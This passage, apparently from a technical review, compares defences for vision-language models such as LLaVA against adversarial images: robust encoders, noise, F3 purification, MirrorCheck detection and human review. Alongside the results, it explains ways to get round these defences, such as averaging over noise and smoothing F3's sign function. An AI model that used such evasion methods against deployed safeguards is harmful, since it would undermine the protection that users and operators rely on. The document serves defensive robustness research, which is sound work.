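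Staying close to CLIP makes these encoders easy to install, but it may also limit how robust they can become. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, point out that FARE trains for only two passes through its data to preserve CLIP's abilities. They instead used encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially on web datasets with billions of images, and then on ImageNet. These encoders' features differ from CLIP's, so the team trained LLaVA's projection layer and language model to use them.

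The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO under the ensemble attack, which tries several reference answers per image, and accuracy on clean TextVQA images:

| Vision encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | TextVQA, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.49 | 5.81 | 3.57 | 2.41 | 44.08% |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.80 | 50.62 | 34.56 | 14.96 | 24.86% |
| FARE | 117.26 | 54.54 | 35.14 | 18.03 | 33.40% |
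| Largest web-trained encoder | 110.40 | 89.68 | 76.59 | 47.12 | 24.34% |

At 4/255, the web-trained encoder scored more than twice as high as FARE on captioning. But the model using it lost almost half of its ability to answer questions about text in clean images. The final round of training on ImageNet is a likely cause, because ImageNet's labels name objects, and training on them favours an encoder that discards the text on a sign or package.

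### Skipping ImageNet

In 2026, Malik and colleagues tested this by using web-trained encoders without the ImageNet stage. Their main choice, AdvXLCLIP-L, had learned to match altered web images with their captions, and is the same size as the CLIP encoder it replaces. With it, LLaVA scored 38.98% on clean TextVQA images, compared with 42.86% for ordinary CLIP in the same study. These are the averages over two captioning datasets (CIDEr) and four question sets (accuracy), with the ensemble attack at 8/255:

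| Vision encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55% | 0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.63 | 11.18 | 46.37% | 13.12% |
| FARE | 87.56 | 13.03 | 48.54% | 14.19% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.86% | 25.92% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, then adversarial training in LLaVA | 92.11 | 43.47 | 49.44% | 30.19% |

Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L scored 28 CIDEr points higher than FARE and was 11.7 percentage points more accurate, a large improvement, and it also did better on clean images. An attacker who had its weights could still reduce its caption score by more than half and its accuracy by half.

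Malik and colleagues conclude that training on images with text matters more than scale alone. Their evidence is that an encoder trained adversarially only on ImageNet labels did worse than FARE under attack, scoring 7.26 on captions and 10.12% on questions. That encoder was also smaller and had seen far less data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of text from the effect of scale. The harm from the ImageNet stage is clearer, because AdvXL-G, a larger encoder that had gone through both stages, scored lower under attack than AdvXLCLIP-L on both tasks (34.39 on captions and 22.40% on questions).

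Training a vision-language model around each candidate encoder takes a lot of compute, so a quick test was also proposed. The test fits a single matrix that converts a robust encoder's features into CLIP's, then measures how well the converted features match images with the right text under a weak attack. Encoders trained on web data did well on this test and later worked well in LLaVA, while the encoder trained only on ImageNet did badly at both. Only a few encoders went through both stages, so the test may be less reliable for telling apart encoders of similar quality.

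### Adversarial training inside the model

The last row of the table shows the effect of adding adversarial training of the projection layer and the language model, with the encoder's weights frozen. This raised scores under attack by another 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3 percentage points, but lowered scores on clean images by 4.0 CIDEr points and 2.4 percentage points. When Malik and colleagues also trained the encoder this way, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, apparently because the training undid part of what the encoder had learned from the web data.

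The same training failed when it started from ordinary CLIP. Average CIDEr on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, while both scores under attack stayed close to zero. A plausible explanation is that PGD could still push the frozen encoder's features almost anywhere. If the features of an altered horse photograph no longer indicate a horse, adjusting the language model can't recover that information, and training may mostly teach the model to rely less on images. The experiment shows that the encoder has to be robust before training the rest of the model helps. CLIP can still be made more robust by changing its weights, as FARE and Sim-CLIP do.

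### How common attacks must be

The averages make it possible to estimate when a robust encoder is worth its cost, in the manner of Raff and colleagues. If a defence loses $a$ points on clean images and gains $b$ points on attacked ones, and all errors cost the same, it raises the overall score only if the share of attacked images exceeds

$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Compared with ordinary CLIP, FARE loses 6.0 percentage points on clean questions and gains 14.2 on attacked ones, so it gives more correct answers overall only if attacks make up more than about 30% of inputs. For AdvXLCLIP-L the threshold is 9.4%. With the additional adversarial training it rises to 14.5%, so the most robust model in the table is not the best choice unless attacks are very common or very harmful. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold for AdvXLCLIP-L falls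 to about 1%. That attack rate is still high for an image assistant or a shopping agent, but it may be realistic for a content filter, whose users have a reason to attack it.

This calculation leaves out one cost, because the clean images in these tests are mostly good photographs. Malik and colleagues also damaged COCO photographs in ordinary ways, at five levels of severity. The table shows how much of the caption score each model lost between the mildest level and the worst:

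| Damage | CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.5% | 84.3% | 60.8% |
| Low contrast | 31.2% | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| Out of focus | 26.6% | 61.4% | 47.5% |
| Random noise | 33.9% | 55.7% | 31.2% |
| JPEG compression | 10.7% | 7.7% | 3.0% |

They stress that their encoders perform better than FARE, which is true for most kinds of damage, but ordinary CLIP performs far better than either in fog and low contrast. This may be because adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore small differences in pixel values, and in fog a pedestrian may differ only slightly from the background. A car or a blind person's phone would encounter fog and poor focus much more often than an adversarial image.

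### Attackers who use the wrong encoder

The attacked scores above assume that the attacker has the weights of the protected model. An attacker who expects ordinary CLIP does much worse. Malik and colleagues computed adversarial images on LLaVA with CLIP and gave them to versions of LLaVA with other encoders. At 4/255, the images reduced the CLIP version's COCO score to 2.98, but the FARE version scored 117.39, about the same as on clean images. Images computed on the FARE version transferred somewhat better, reducing the CLIP version's score to 88.83 at 4/255 and 44.90 at 8/255.

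All of these models used the same language model, so the result also confirms how much the attack depends on the encoder. A company that keeps its robust encoder secret would be well protected against images made on public CLIP, but these attacks were not designed to transfer. Malik and colleagues also tested an attack that was designed to transfer, computed on five encoders at a budget of 16/255. Under this attack, the models with web-trained encoders named the main object 10 to 12 percentage points more often than the next best robust model.

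Putting a robust encoder next to an ordinary one does not protect the model, because the attacker needs to corrupt only the weaker encoder. LLaVA with AdvXL-G alone scored 93.21 on COCO under attack at 4/255. With both AdvXL-G and CLIP, it scored higher on clean images but fell to 18.07 under attack, close to the 12.35 of CLIP alone.

### Adding noise before the model reads the image

Operators who can't retrain a model can still process the images it receives. Malik and colleagues added random noise to each image and found that the performance of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP on attacked images rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. They attribute this to the attack's reliance on a precise combination of pixel changes, which noise disturbs. A clean image keeps roughly the same features when noise shifts it a little. As they increased the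 noise, the cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean images rose from 0.53 to 0.71. With their most robust model, it was about 0.95 even without noise.

In the basic version of this test, the attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know about the noise. An attacker who does know can compute the alteration on many noisy copies at once:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(v+\delta+n_k),$$

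where $n_1,\dots,n_K$ are separate samples of the noise and $L$ is the loss on the correct answer. An alteration that works only without noise has a low average loss, so the optimisation abandons it for one that does harm under most kinds of noise. Noise still helped against this averaging attack, though not against one that adapts fully, so Malik and colleagues recommend it only against attackers with limited knowledge. An averaging attack can itself be too weak to settle the matter. The random part of the averaged gradient shrinks only with the square root of $K$, so ten noisy copies still leave about a third of it.

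Noise also fails against some attackers who don't adapt to it. In *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used an attack that lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy on 1,000 VQAv2 questions from 75.95% to 24.88%. Adding noise of up to 16/255 left accuracy at 24.80%, and noise of up to 32/255 raised it only to 31.34%. Their attack penalised large changes but set no fixed limit per pixel, so the noise may have been too small compared with the attack's changes to the image.

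### Purifying the image with more noise

Zhang and colleagues noticed that noise did change something useful even when the answers stayed wrong. They looked at attention from the first word of the answer to the image tokens, which differs between clean and attacked images. In a noisy copy of an attacked image, that attention was closer to the clean pattern. Their method, F3, uses the noisy copy as a guide. If $v'$ is the image that arrives, $n$ is random noise and $A$ is the attention pattern, F3 computes

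$$v_p = v' - \beta\, w \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{v'}\,\|A(v')-A(v'+n)\|_2\big)$$

and gives $v_p$ to the model. This is an attack step in reverse. It moves each pixel in the direction that brings the attention closer to that of the noisy copy, by at most $\beta$, with a separate strength $w$ between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The result looks noisier than the image that arrived, but only the model sees it.

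With $\beta$ at 32/255, accuracy on attacked questions rose from 24.88% to 54.74%, while accuracy on clean ones fell from 75.95% to 63.26%. By the formula above, attacks would have to make up 30% of all images before F3 improved overall accuracy, the same share as for FARE. A weaker setting of 8/255 reduced clean accuracy less, to 68.10%, but raised accuracy on attacked questions only to 35.99%.

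F3 needs no training, but it makes answering about four times slower. DiffPure, an older method, adds noise to an image, then uses an image-generating model to remove it. It recovered more accuracy than F3 in one comparison on InstructBLIP (61.64% versus 52.52%), but took around 50 times as long as answering without a defence.

Zhang and colleagues also tested F3 against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and averages over its random noise. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 60.23% under this attack, compared with 54.92% when it used F3 against an attack that ignored the defence. Knowing about the defence should never make an attacker do worse, so the difference comes from the settings. The adaptive attack had a budget of 8/255 instead of 16/255. To save time, Zhang and colleagues also ran it for 20 steps with 10 noisy copies instead of the usual 100 steps with 20, a tenth of the computation.

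In a similar test on captions, the attack lowered an undefended model's COCO score only from 154.5 to 99.5, whereas strong attacks on undefended models bring it close to zero. F3 raised the score to 116.5, but success against such a weak attack is little evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker. A stronger test would also have to account for the sign function in F3's formula. The function's slope is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use its gradient to tell how the purification responds to a change in the pixels. Attackers can get around this by computing gradients through a smooth approximation.

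### Drawing the caption and comparing

A detector doesn't try to repair the answer but warns that something is wrong with the image. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, have the vision-language model describe the image $v$, then give the description $c$ to an image generator $G$ such as Stable Diffusion. If the description is true, the generated picture should resemble the original. The detector raises an alarm when

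$$\cos\big(f(v),\, f(G(c))\big) < \tau,$$

where $f$ is an image encoder and $\tau$ a threshold chosen in advance. If an altered photograph of horses yields a caption about a giraffe, the generator draws a giraffe, and the two pictures have dissimilar features. A second version picks the generator and several encoders at random and slightly disturbs the encoders' weights each time, so that an attacker can't prepare for a particular combination.

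They tested the detector on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would be right half of the time. For Schlarmann and Hein's untargeted attack, the detectors classified these shares of images correctly:

| Detector | LLaVA | OpenFlamingo |
|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck, fixed parts | 82% | 81% |
| MirrorCheck, random parts | 85% | 81% |
| Compare answers to filtered copies (JailGuard) | 85% | 87% |
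| Compare answers to cropped copies (DPS) | 85% | 86% |
| Compare the answers of five models | 62% | 60% |

MirrorCheck did much better on several targeted attacks, where it was right up to 99% of the time. On Schlarmann and Hein's attack, it had no advantage over asking the model about altered copies of the image, which requires no image generator. But when BLIP-2 was attacked with the untargeted method that Dong and colleagues had used on Bard, MirrorCheck was right 98% of the time with fixed parts and 95% with random ones, compared with 95% for cropped copies and 89% for filtered ones. MirrorCheck is still likely to miss the most believable errors. For example, the caption "A small puppy sitting on a fence" produces a picture of a dog, which may look similar enough to a photograph of a dog lying on the ground to pass the check.

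A detector with 85% accuracy also raises far more false alarms than real ones when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 images, ten of them adversarial, and the detector misclassifies 15% of each kind. It raises about 1,500 false alarms and catches eight or nine attacks, so only about one alarm in 177 is genuine. The operator could make the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more attacks.

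Fares and colleagues tested MirrorCheck against an attacker who knew all its parts, averaged over its random choices and used a smooth approximation where the text blocks the gradient. The detector was right in at least 98% of cases when it used seven or more encoders. The test used only ten pairs of an image and a target, and even a detector that caught all ten might still miss a quarter of such attacks. The test was also targeted, and an untargeted attacker has an easier task because any false caption will do as long as the image generated from it looks enough like the original. The full check took about 15 seconds per image, or 1.2 seconds with a faster image-generator setting, which detected slightly fewer attacks.

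### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest defence is to tell the model that the image may be adversarial. Such warnings did little for models with ordinary CLIP encoders under the ensemble attack, and Malik and colleagues found the same when they added random characters or an unrelated sentence about clouds over an ancient city to the prompt. These additions helped somewhat more on models with robust encoders, where some correct visual information had survived. Cui and colleagues got larger gains by describing the correct object in the prompt, but an application doesn't know what that object is.

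### Declining, comparing and asking a person

An application can limit the harm from a vulnerable model, for example by giving no answer when the model is uncertain. Bing Chat did something similar when it refused some of Dong and colleagues' altered photographs because it detected noise, but it still misidentified many others. A rule based on uncertainty would probably catch gibberish more reliably than believable errors, because Hoscilowicz and Janicki found that entropy rose less for confident false descriptions. An attack on the answer loss can even lower entropy.

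There is better evidence for comparing answers to several versions of an image. In Fares and colleagues' tests with untargeted attacks, detectors that used filtered or cropped copies were right at least 85% of the time. In *PDA*, splitting a question into simpler ones restored much of LLaVA's accuracy. But attackers can also optimise for several versions, as Yuan and colleagues did with cropped images.

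A vote among five models did little better than chance. Comparing models still looks promising, because Wang and colleagues found that different models gave unrelated answers to the same adversarial image. But the models may also have described many clean images differently enough to cause false alarms. Disagreement would be easier to interpret if the models answered narrow questions with short answers, such as whether a banknote is a ten or a twenty, instead of giving free descriptions.

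A person who sees the original image can catch errors that all of these checks miss, as when a participant's friend found mould on a cheese that the app had declared mould-free. The tests of robust encoders, F3 and MirrorCheck did not include human reviewers, so they don't show how often people would notice an error in routine work. If a detector flags 1,500 clean images for every eight or nine attacks, reviewers would probably soon stop looking closely. Review is more practical for decisions that rarely need it and can wait, such as purchases above a certain price or the removal of a photograph. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react can't review a steering command in time, so a car needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the camera, such as radar that can trigger the brakes.
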